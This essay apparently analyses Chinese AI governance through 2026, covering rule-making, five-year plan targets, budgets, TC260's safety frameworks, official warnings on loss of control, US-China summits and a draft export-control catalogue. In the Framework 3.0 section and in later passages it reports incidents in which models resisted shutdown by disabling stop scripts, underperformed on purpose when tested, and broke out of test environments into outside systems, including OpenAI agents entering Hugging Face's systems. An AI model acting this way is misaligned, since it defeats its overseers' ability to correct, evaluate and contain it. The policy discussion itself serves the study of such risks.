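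China's AI rules also take years to develop, so the mood in the year they are published can be a poor guide to why they were written. Sheehan traces the recommendation-algorithm rules of 2021 to worries about the news app Toutiao, which chose stories for each reader and weakened the Party's power to decide what everyone saw. Officials were studying the problem between 2017 and 2020, mostly during the period when China had few AI rules. In 2020, a magazine article described how delivery apps pushed couriers into danger. The public was furious, and within a year the draft rules included protections for workers. Sheehan finds that mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and companies shaped these rules, while Xi set only the general direction.

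DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a similar process as "trigger-based regulation", in which the state lets a technology spread and steps in once the harm is visible and politically important. That would explain the couriers' protections and the companion rules without reference to growth. Testing this explanation against the cycle would require a period when China was confident and booming and AI had caused no recent scandal. Only the cycle predicts new limits in such a period.

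Rivalry between agencies may explain the 2023 reversal. The CAC, which has a mandate to control content, wrote a strict draft, and agencies with a stake in growth then helped to soften it. If this is the usual process, final rules should tend to be looser than CAC drafts in good years as well as bad ones. Another possible reason, suggested by the Carnegie Endowment, is that officials decided chatbots threatened the Party less than they had feared, because a chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one user while a social media post can reach millions.

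The effect of American policy is harder to separate from the effect of confidence. The chip controls of October 2022 came weeks before ChatGPT, and both led Chinese leaders to see their country's AI industry as vulnerable. The leaders might have relaxed the rules because of the controls even if ChatGPT had not been released.

China's steps on frontier risk ran counter to the cycle, because they came while it was trying to catch up. China took part in the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, and in July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety.

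## What plans and budgets put first

China has changed its AI rules repeatedly since 2017, but it has kept planning for more AI in more of the economy. Officials have good reason to follow these plans. Concordia AI explains in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that five-year plans shape budgets, regulators' agendas and bureaucratic incentives for years. Officials will usually put a number their superiors check ahead of a goal that nobody measures, so it matters which goals have numbers, deadlines and a responsible agency.

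### Targets for adoption and for safety

AI+ has the clearest numerical targets. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set a target of more than 70 per cent "penetration" for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China is supposed to have a fully "intelligent economy" by 2035. The State Council did not define penetration. Ordinary phone replacement could bring China most of the way to the targets if officials count people who own a phone with AI features, but 90 per cent by 2030 is extremely ambitious if they count companies that let agents handle real tasks.

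The NDRC coordinates the programme, and every region and ministry has to carry it out. One paragraph near the end deals with safety. It promises better risk assessment, early warnings and an emergency response system, but gives no number, date or lead agency for any of them. A later manufacturing plan, the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), commits ministries to selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The same passage commits them to improving safety governance "comprehensively", but again gives no measure of success.

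The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, covers AI at far greater length than the plan before it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in a DigiChina forum on the plan, counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Concordia AI counts 30 in the new plan. The new plan's AI provisions are mainly about putting the technology to use, whereas the previous plan treated AI mostly as a field of frontier science and referred only briefly to safety technology.

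Safety also gets more space. In the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated into English by EUCLERA, the government promises to manage AI risks over a system's "full lifecycle", with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to strengthen algorithm filing and security assessment. The same chapter names only three specific harms, all mainly matters of social protection: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. It doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, although Concordia AI considers general wording sensible in a document that has to last five years. The research priorities include interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, which could help with frontier risk.

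None of the plan's 20 main indicators measures AI safety. The two security indicators concern grain and energy. According to *Breakdown of Li Qiang's Work Report & 2026 Budgets Report* (2026), all six of the plan's major security projects also concern grain and energy, while 28 projects are meant to strengthen industry and technology.

| Goal | Number | Deadline | Agency named |
|---|---|---|---|
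| Use of AI agents and smart devices (AI+) | Over 70%, then over 90% | 2027 and 2030 | NDRC, as coordinator of AI+ |
| Core digital industries' share of the economy (five-year plan) | 12.5%, up from 10.5% | 2030 | None |
| Growth in research spending (five-year plan) | Over 7% a year | Each year to 2030 | None |
| Risk monitoring and emergency response (AI+) | None | None | None specifically |
| Life-cycle risk management (five-year plan) | None | None before the plan ends in 2030 | None |

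The two growth targets from the five-year plan are "anticipatory", which means the government expects to reach them but does not treat them as hard obligations. Eight other indicators are "binding", including a 17 per cent cut in carbon emissions per unit of output, cleaner air and more forest. China's planners can therefore impose measurable limits that cost industry money, but they have not done so for AI.

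Adoption is easier to count than safety, which may explain part of the gap. Planners cannot set a sensible yearly target for disasters avoided, but they could count the share of leading models that pass tests for dangerous abilities, or set a date by which such tests must exist. The government already reports a yearly figure for accidents at work, which fell by 8.7 per cent in 2025.

Attention to AI has grown more gradually in the premier's annual work reports. According to Concordia AI, the 2024 report mentioned AI only briefly, and the 2025 report added large models, AI phones and robots. In the *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026), Premier Li Qiang promised faster use of AI agents, support for open-source communities and new "hyper-scale" computing clusters. It was the first work report to mention AI governance, in a single sentence promising "steps" to improve it. The NDRC's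 report that month was a little more specific, calling for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. The NDRC's minister cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

### What the state spends

The headline figures in China's budget have no separate line for AI. The closest is the central government's science and technology budget, which covers everything from medicine to space and rose by 10 per cent to 426.4 billion yuan (about $63 billion) in 2026. Local governments spend much more. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) puts the whole science and technology budget for 2025 at 1.24 trillion yuan, about three times what the central government spent that year.

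The best figures for AI alone are outside forecasts. Bank of America expected Chinese capital spending on AI to reach $84 billion to $98 billion in 2025, including $56 billion from government and $24 billion from internet companies (Tech Wire Asia, 2025). Researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected big technology companies and the three main telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan (roughly $68 billion). The operators are state-owned, so the same computing centre could count as government spending in one estimate and company spending in another.

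The most quoted figure for computing centres, 2 trillion yuan over five years, is a projection that probably includes company money, not a sum that the state has set aside. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that China was preparing a plan of that size for data centres using at least 80 per cent domestic chips. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the number to January 2025, when officials predicted that new guidelines on data infrastructure would "drive" about that much total investment. It comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies are on course to spend $760 billion in 2026.

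State investment funds are just as hard to break down. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to the US Congress in April, puts a new national venture capital fund at $138 billion and names robotics as a key target. That figure is for the whole fund, not a yearly budget for AI. The National Development and Reform Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026) earmarks 800 billion yuan from special treasury bonds for major national projects. Technological self-reliance is the first priority listed, but the same money must also pay for urban pipelines, farmland and universities.

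Support for chips often does not appear as spending. China's finance ministry has proposed that officials discount the price of domestic products by 20 per cent when they compare bids, Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum. A Chinese bid of 120 yuan would then count as 96 and beat a foreign bid of 100. The state would pay 20 yuan more without recording a subsidy. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have also reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half.

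Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded that of US federal and state governments, while private investment was far larger in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index, cited in Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026), puts private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure evidently leaves out much of what large companies spend on their own data centres. Alibaba alone invested 126 billion yuan, about €15 billion, in the year to March 2026, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Even with such spending included, BOFIT puts investment by Chinese companies an order of magnitude below that of American ones.

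There is no comparable figure for public funding of AI safety research in China. The government does support some of this work. The Wire China (2025) reports that Chinese researchers and policy experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association with government backing in February 2025, as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The lack of a figure doesn't prove that funding is small, since ten safety projects of 100 million yuan each would make up less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the central science budget and would not be visible in the total. But without a figure, no one outside the government can check whether safety research is growing as fast as the computing centres.

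### Provinces in competition

Local governments do much of the spending and compete with each other. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that they raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without regard for power supply or demand. Small, scattered centres then competed for the same scarce AI chips. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes an ambitious city with three national development zones, four technology parks and about 2,000 research and high-tech enterprises. Wuhan expected its computing networks to reach 30 exaflops (30 billion billion calculations per second) in 2025.

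Beijing is now trying to control this race. The five-year plan calls for "orderly" construction of computing centres and for lists of what local governments may and may not do to attract investment. Li promised tighter rules on local tax breaks and subsidies. These limits are meant to reduce waste, and could even speed up AI development by moving chips from half-used local centres to large clusters. The NDRC still intends to allow "appropriate surplus capacity" in emerging industries, so it accepts some waste for the sake of growth.

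The competition gives local leaders little reason to care about frontier risk, since a mayor can show visitors a new computing centre but not an accident that testing prevented. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is an important exception. It runs some of China's most serious tests for frontier risk, and is one of several state-backed laboratories that local governments set up. Chan credits these laboratories with a key role in basic research and industry standards. A city that wants a leading research institute can therefore end up funding safety work too.

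### General AI or adoption

The most disputed phrase in the five-year plan is a promise to explore "pathways towards general AI". According to Concordia AI, the term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or AI with many uses. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan prefers the second reading and notes that the term is absent from the 2026 work report, which suggests to Costigan that the goal is a longer-term one.

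Many analysts think Beijing cares more about adoption than about AGI. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to boost a wide range of industries and services and are not aiming for AGI. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, contrasts American investment in frontier models with a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* reads the five-year plan in much the same way. China's targets support this view, since they set percentages and dates for agents and smart devices but not for general AI.

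Other analysts see a race. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". Believers can point to the stated goals of Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, who wants to build an AI "brain", give it hands and feet, and train it further on the results of its actions. DeepSeek and Alibaba have also spoken of AGI as a goal. A company's goals are weak evidence of the government's, but Beijing has not told these companies to stop.

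CSET's study of Wuhan argues that exposing AI to real-world challenges is itself a step towards general AI. If so, a robot in a Wuhan factory serves both adoption and the pursuit of general AI, and the AI+ targets cannot show which goal matters more to Beijing.

China's lower spending on frontier models isn't conclusive either, because American export controls limit the chips that its companies can buy. Without these controls, they might spend far more. There is also a small sign of growing ambition. In the five-year plan, the government promised only feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, but in the work report of the same month, Li promised to launch projects. Such clusters can train frontier models, though they can also run existing models for millions of users.

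On balance, the official documents fit the adoption reading better. A government focused on adoption would lose relatively little at first from a pause in training the largest models, because hospitals and factories could go on using existing ones. It might even welcome a pause that held back the American companies in the lead. But officials who don't expect general AI soon will also see less need for a pause, and they would resist limits on agents, robots or open release, which their adoption targets depend on.

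A government racing to build general AI would lose much more from a pause, and would want strong proof that its rival had stopped too. But leaders who believe such systems are close also have more reason to fear losing control of them. If deploying AI is itself a route to general AI, a pause limited to large training runs would leave that route open.

Military demand makes a pause harder under any of these readings, because leaders may be less willing to wait for weapons than for better factory software. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan prioritizes "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems.

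### When two goals conflict

The five-year plan's core principles include "ensuring both development and security". The plan also calls economic development the "central task", a long-standing Party formula that suggests growth generally comes first. An official could not use either phrase to decide what to do with a particular model that is both useful and dangerous.

Plans that promote a technology can be a poor guide to whether the government will restrict it. China's State Council promoted AI "companionship" applications in its AI+ initiative, and the five-year plan did so again in March 2026. In April, China banned virtual partners for minors.

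The wording on security assessment is also unclear. The State Council's AI+ document proposes to "optimize" the filing system, while the five-year plan calls for strengthening it. An official could cite the first document to justify approving a model faster and the second to justify holding it back.

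## Official warnings and talks with the United States

Chinese officials have warned more and more plainly since 2024 that people could lose control of AI. So far they have asked for monitoring, emergency plans and human control, but they haven't asked developers to slow down. Because the warnings concern frontier risk, which China's filing tests and numerical targets mostly leave out, they might be a sign that Beijing would accept limits on its most capable models.

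### Three editions of TC260's framework

TC260, the standards committee below the CAC, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. No edition is binding.

TC260 presented its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal. The framework treated loss of control as a remote possibility. TC260 could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Geopolitechs calls Version 1.0 more of a "declaration" of goals and principles.

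In the 2025 edition, TC260 wrote that such a crisis could start with a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The CAC later published an expert's interpretation that linked this principle to threats to human survival. When Sheehan asked people involved in the framework what the new passages meant, they said the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

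TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI. It calls for monitoring whether AI's progress will outrun human foresight and control.

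The drafters also list incidents from industry reports. Some models did not obey an order to shut down and rewrote or disabled the script that would have stopped them. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. A new appendix, nine pages long in Chinese, covers how to manage risks from AI agents.

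TC260 promises to study shared norms for catastrophic AI risks, but in the same paragraph it calls innovation and development the "first task". It also wants regulators to use "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies can try new products and correct mistakes.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. A company that ignores the advice on agents therefore breaks no law, though it may have more trouble with regulators.

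### The Politburo, Xi and *Qiushi*

Unlike a standards committee, the Politburo, which consists of the Party's 24 top officials, can make commitments on behalf of China's leaders. On 25 April 2025 it held its first study session on AI since 2018. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports that Xi spoke there of "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the government had not used about AI before. Xi also called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which was more specific than earlier high-level language.

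Much of the speech was about development. Xi wanted breakthroughs in basic research, self-reliance in advanced chips, and help for the industry through taxes, financing and government purchases. The official summary did not mention generative AI or general AI, so it is unclear what the "risks" were. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an expert in computer vision who had rarely discussed large models in public, but three months later he warned of loss of control through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

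Xi was more direct at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he said that AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina describes the speech as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. His warning in January was about future technologies in general.

The most dramatic warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan, says there are signs that frontier models are escaping human constraints. It warns that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations and could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later, so the editors evidently stood by it.

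*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of progress.

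The passage is one sentence in a long essay on international governance. Qing Yuan complains that governance can't keep pace with the technology, but proposes speeding up governance, with better tools for finding and tracing risks. Qing Yuan also asks governments to leave industry room to experiment.

The clearest warnings come from *Qiushi*'s author and TC260's experts, who describe the danger in some detail but cannot order a company to stop anything. Xi could order a laboratory to stop training a model, but his public remarks are brief and general. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's seven top officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025. This may be the closest a senior leader has come to questioning the pace of development, but the official was criticizing competition between countries and made no commitment on China's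 behalf.

The texts are also less independent than they look. Framework 3.0 opens with words that *Qiushi* quotes from Xi's Shanghai speech. The framework and the *Qiushi* essay share a nearly identical sentence on laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and keeping AI under human control, and much of that list goes back to the Politburo session. Treating these texts as separate pieces of evidence therefore partly means counting the same statement several times. But the repetition shows that the wording has become official doctrine, which lower officials can safely quote when they propose a new standard.

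### The reply to Anthropic

Researchers at Anthropic had warned that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade, and the company's head had called for slower development. When Chinese media responded in September 2026, the Global Times, a state newspaper, at first reported the researchers' fears as news. Its report, translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026), ran under a headline about a "Doomsday Warning".

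But the Global Times attacked the proposal to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline published with the Straits Times report. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

Chinese editors had some reason to distrust Anthropic. In May the company had published a paper on keeping America's lead in AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes that paper as a call for measures to slow China's development. A company that first wants to slow its rivals and then wants everyone to slow down can easily look self-interested. A worldwide pause would also keep China in second place. But the suspicion of a plot to hold China back makes no sense for a pause that only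 American companies observed, because that would let China catch up.

State television asked Wen about a slowdown in an interview about Framework 3.0. In 华侨网's repost, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that exchange appears under a heading that China has always given equal weight to safety and development. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, leaned more toward speed. Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, while acknowledging the need for balance.

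The Global Times's attack is stronger evidence of Beijing's priorities than another warning would have been, because it responded to a specific limit. But the editors were rejecting an American company's proposal during a trade and technology dispute, and they might treat a Chinese or United Nations proposal differently.

### How seriously to take the warnings

One sceptical reading is that the warnings are diplomacy. China wants to lead the writing of international AI rules, which would be hard if it ignored catastrophic risks. Thorbecke points out that Framework 3.0 also appeared in English and considers it clearly aimed at Western audiences.

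Sheehan and Singer considered the same objection to the 2025 edition and concluded that its main audience was Chinese. TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly met the following week. At the UN meetings, China instead presented a plan for spreading AI. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited Chinese organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks, an unlikely step if the framework were only a diplomatic gesture. TC260 released version 3.0 at the same domestic event, so their argument still applies.

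Other sceptics think that official "safety" means the safety of the regime. Colville of the China Media Project puts political security at the centre of the Chinese concept, and DigiChina finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. A Party leader who wants AI under human control may mean under the Party's control. Fear of misaligned AI and fear of losing power are both reasons to want a working off switch, but a government concerned mainly with its own power also has reason to put officials inside laboratories, and much less reason to publish test results or let foreigners check them.

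The warnings can also serve as criticism of American companies. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Mythos from Anthropic and GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI, as possible threats to the computer systems behind China's essential services, according to The Straits Times. TC260 lists foreign export controls among the safety risks in Framework 3.0, and faults closed models, the kind most leading American companies sell, because outsiders can't easily audit them. Chinese officials could also use an incident from July 2026 to promote Chinese AI on safety grounds. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face then analysed the break-in with a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, because more restricted American models proved less useful.

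However, TC260 also criticizes China's own products. In the same passage, it warns that users can remove or weaken the safeguards of open models and that developers can't repair every copy. TC260 would have had no reason to include this if it had intended the framework only as a criticism of Silicon Valley.

Chinese officials' fears about AI may be sincere. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, says the Party under Xi plans for the worst case more than any other regime. Some of Sheehan's contacts said Chinese officials seemed shaken by Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because hackers could exploit it. Others had heard officials dismiss it as one more cyber problem.

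New institutions are better evidence of China's sincerity than the wording of its official warnings. In early 2026 China set up a working group on technical standards for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests models for frontier risks. A year earlier, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the launch a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI but expect the association to face substantial challenges at home. The association gives foreign institutes someone to talk to, but it is unclear whether it can influence a Chinese company that is about to release a dangerous model.

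At least some of the experts behind these texts are probably sincere, and Xi may be too, but their sincerity does not show what they would give up. People at American AI companies have expressed the same fears for years and kept building larger models.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Gewirtz recalls that Chinese officials at first rebuffed the Biden administration's efforts to discuss AI safety, partly because they resented export controls. They changed their minds when they realized that other countries expected China and the United States to lead and that talking had little downside. China's attendance is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because a government intent on developing AI quickly would also attend talks with so little downside.

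The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. By Fudan University's account, they exchanged views on technical risks, global governance and their other concerns. In Lima that November, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more followed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

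The Trump administration took office in 2025 and never put a second round of talks on the agenda. Senior American officials were openly mocking AI safety at the time, so Beijing can't be blamed for the gap. AI Safety in China even read Xi's remarks to Trump at a 2025 meeting as a possible sign that China wanted to continue the talks. Mythos then changed opinions in Washington, and AI came up at all three of the leaders' meetings in 2026.

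| Summit | What Trump or US officials reported | What Xi or Chinese officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talk of "possibly working together for guardrails"; a planned protocol to keep models from non-state actors | The leaders had constructive exchanges and agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | AI must stay under human control |
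| Shenzhen, November | Agreement on "joint guardrails"; humans to stay involved in military decisions | AI should stay "always under human control" |

At least in public, the protocol at the Beijing summit came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC that the two countries would set one up to keep criminals and terrorists from getting powerful models. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, but the statement that Fudan quotes does not mention a protocol. Neither government fully disclosed the agenda or the arrangements.

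American officials worry about foreign terrorists with biological weapons, but Sheehan thinks Chinese officials see terrorism as mainly domestic and fear the United States most. Gewirtz disagrees and attributes Beijing's relative calm about such weapons to its assumptions about what AI can add to existing methods. If Gewirtz is right, a convincing test result could change Chinese officials' minds, but it would change fewer if Sheehan is right, because they would still see the attackers as someone else's problem.

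The September summit produced the most practical result so far. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States had announced a dialogue and an incident channel. Thorbecke is unimpressed by the channel because it can only help after something has gone wrong. During the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon's Chinese counterparts declined its call on a crisis line.

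Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced the agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, and Bessent added the point about military decisions. China's published record of the meeting is short. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement.

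In both Beijing and Shenzhen, the American side reported specific promises, while China published a more general account. The Americans may have described their hopes as settled commitments, since Bessent had reason to present the talks as a success. Chinese officials may also have agreed to more in private than they were ready to publish. Until Beijing puts the promises in its own documents, they are better evidence of what Washington wants from China than of what China has accepted.

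### What would be stronger evidence

Official statements show which fears the leadership allows people to discuss, and sometimes what regulators will work on next. Under May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, for example, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

Statements are poor evidence of what a government would give up. In the invented figures used earlier, a state that puts restraint first has a 95 per cent chance of making a responsible-sounding statement, and a state that puts speed first has a 90 per cent chance. Six independent statements would raise the probability that a state puts restraint first from 50 per cent to only about 58 per cent. China's warnings are not independent, so they would raise it by less.

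Sheehan wants the Chinese and American governments to exchange fairly general information about how they test for dangerous abilities, and expects little from grander bargains. Chinese laboratories do far less of this testing than American ones, which Sheehan attributes to the effort they already spend complying with domestic rules. The exchange could also spread dangerous abilities, because a laboratory that learns how to measure one may also learn how to build it. Discussing methods would be only modest evidence of restraint. It would be stronger evidence if Chinese officials ran an agreed test on an unreleased Chinese model and reported a bad result to the United States, because they would be giving up secrecy and prestige, which a state interested only in speed would be unlikely to do.

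The incident channel would become meaningful once one side used it against its own interest. Chinese systems will create occasions to do so. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has already exploited a loophole in a test environment, though an escape into a foreign company's network would be far more serious. If a Chinese laboratory discovered one of its agents inside an American company's servers and Beijing called before the Americans noticed, the call would show that Chinese officials value containment enough to accept embarrassment. It would show very little if it came after newspapers had reported the story.

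The strongest evidence would be a limit that outsiders could verify, such as a rule that a laboratory must stop using a model that has broken out of a test until inspectors approve the fix. Such a rule would slow development, and a government that broke it would risk getting caught. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, thinks China has little willingness to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, although its standards allow developers to hire outside assessors.

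*Qiushi*'s essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperation on flood forecasts might build some trust, but it would not require either country to hold back a model. Nothing Trump or Bessent has described publicly includes a verified limit, so Beijing has not yet had to accept or refuse one.

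## Decisions that cost China something

Through its AI policy, China has given up foreign sales, foreign investment and computing power, mainly to keep its technology at home and to depend less on American suppliers. No known decision clearly slowed AI development because of risks from frontier AI. The closest case is a Chinese company's two-week delay in publishing one model. The reason for each sacrifice affects what it shows about Beijing's priorities, since restricting exports to protect a lead doesn't show that Beijing would accept a limit that made it lose that lead.

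### The export control draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). The proposal would ban exports of 14 of these technologies and require licences for the other 26.

Rong's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Chinese current affairs magazine, sets out the tests for large models. A company would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model met any one of these conditions:

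- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The compute threshold is the same as in the three American state laws. Those laws require developers that cross it to explain how they handle catastrophic risks, whereas a Chinese developer would have to ask permission before moving the technology abroad. None of the three Chinese conditions concerns the model's safety.

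The ministries would also control models according to their training data. Companies could not export a model of any size that they had trained on what China classes as "core data", and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data".

One threshold for AI agents is the ability to split a task into at least 20 steps, with 90 per cent success on the individual steps. If failures were independent, an agent that only just met this threshold would complete all 20 steps about 12 per cent of the time, so the threshold could cover fairly unreliable agents. Other entries cover the design of AI chips and the fast connections between chips in large computing clusters.

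The draft controls the transfer of technology from China to another country, so most ordinary sales of AI services would continue. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) summarizes the exclusions. For a model that needs a licence, the rules would work as follows:

| What the company does with the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No export licence |
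| Puts a light version on users' devices | No export licence |
| Runs it in the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence available |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign owner | Ordinary licence |

According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the controls do not cover models that are already open. Rong names three models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, so it would need a licence to install the model in a foreign bank's data centre, for example, but not to sell the bank access through an API.

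One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must report who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price. The requirement also covers deals already under way.

So far registration seems to be a small burden. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing by 23 October, which means they needed a week at most. The account speaks for the government and had reason to choose cases that went smoothly.

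Public comments closed on 15 November. The ministries had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December, so the registration duty still applied and the licence requirements and bans were still proposals. Chinese agencies have often loosened AI rules after publishing a draft, and the thresholds could still change.

### Keeping an advantage or limiting misuse

The commerce ministry's spokesperson justified the AI entries partly by frontier risk. The spokesperson said that AI that writes and alters malware by itself could attack critical infrastructure or reach "non-state actors", and that the state had to keep AI under human control. The ban on exporting such malware technology fits this aim, as does a ban in the draft's biomedical section on exporting techniques for enhancing pathogens.

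The conditions for large models fit the aim of keeping an advantage better than the aim of preventing misuse. A model that ranks ninth in the world this year and twentieth next year can help an attacker as much as before, but it no longer meets the ranking test. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a lead, but it makes sense for preventing misuse only if attackers can by then get something better elsewhere.

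The rest of the list supports the same conclusion. It includes methods for making solar panels, and the ministry justifies their inclusion by citing the panels' use in spacecraft and military equipment. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts openly give "preventing the outflow of core technologies" as a reason for updating the catalogue.

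Automatic licences for open releases do little to keep AI from foreign rivals, who can study the published weights, or from criminals, who can use them. They make more sense if the ministries worry mostly about private deals, in which a foreign buyer also gets engineers, code and unpublished methods.

Manus, a start-up that had developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase. Manus announced in August that the deal was over. Rong argues that the case pushed China towards the new export rules.

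The decision cost the owners of Manus a very large sale and showed other founders that moving abroad may not free them from Beijing's control. Beijing's motive was national advantage. The agent would have been no less dangerous under Chinese ownership, and the order did not limit what Manus could build.

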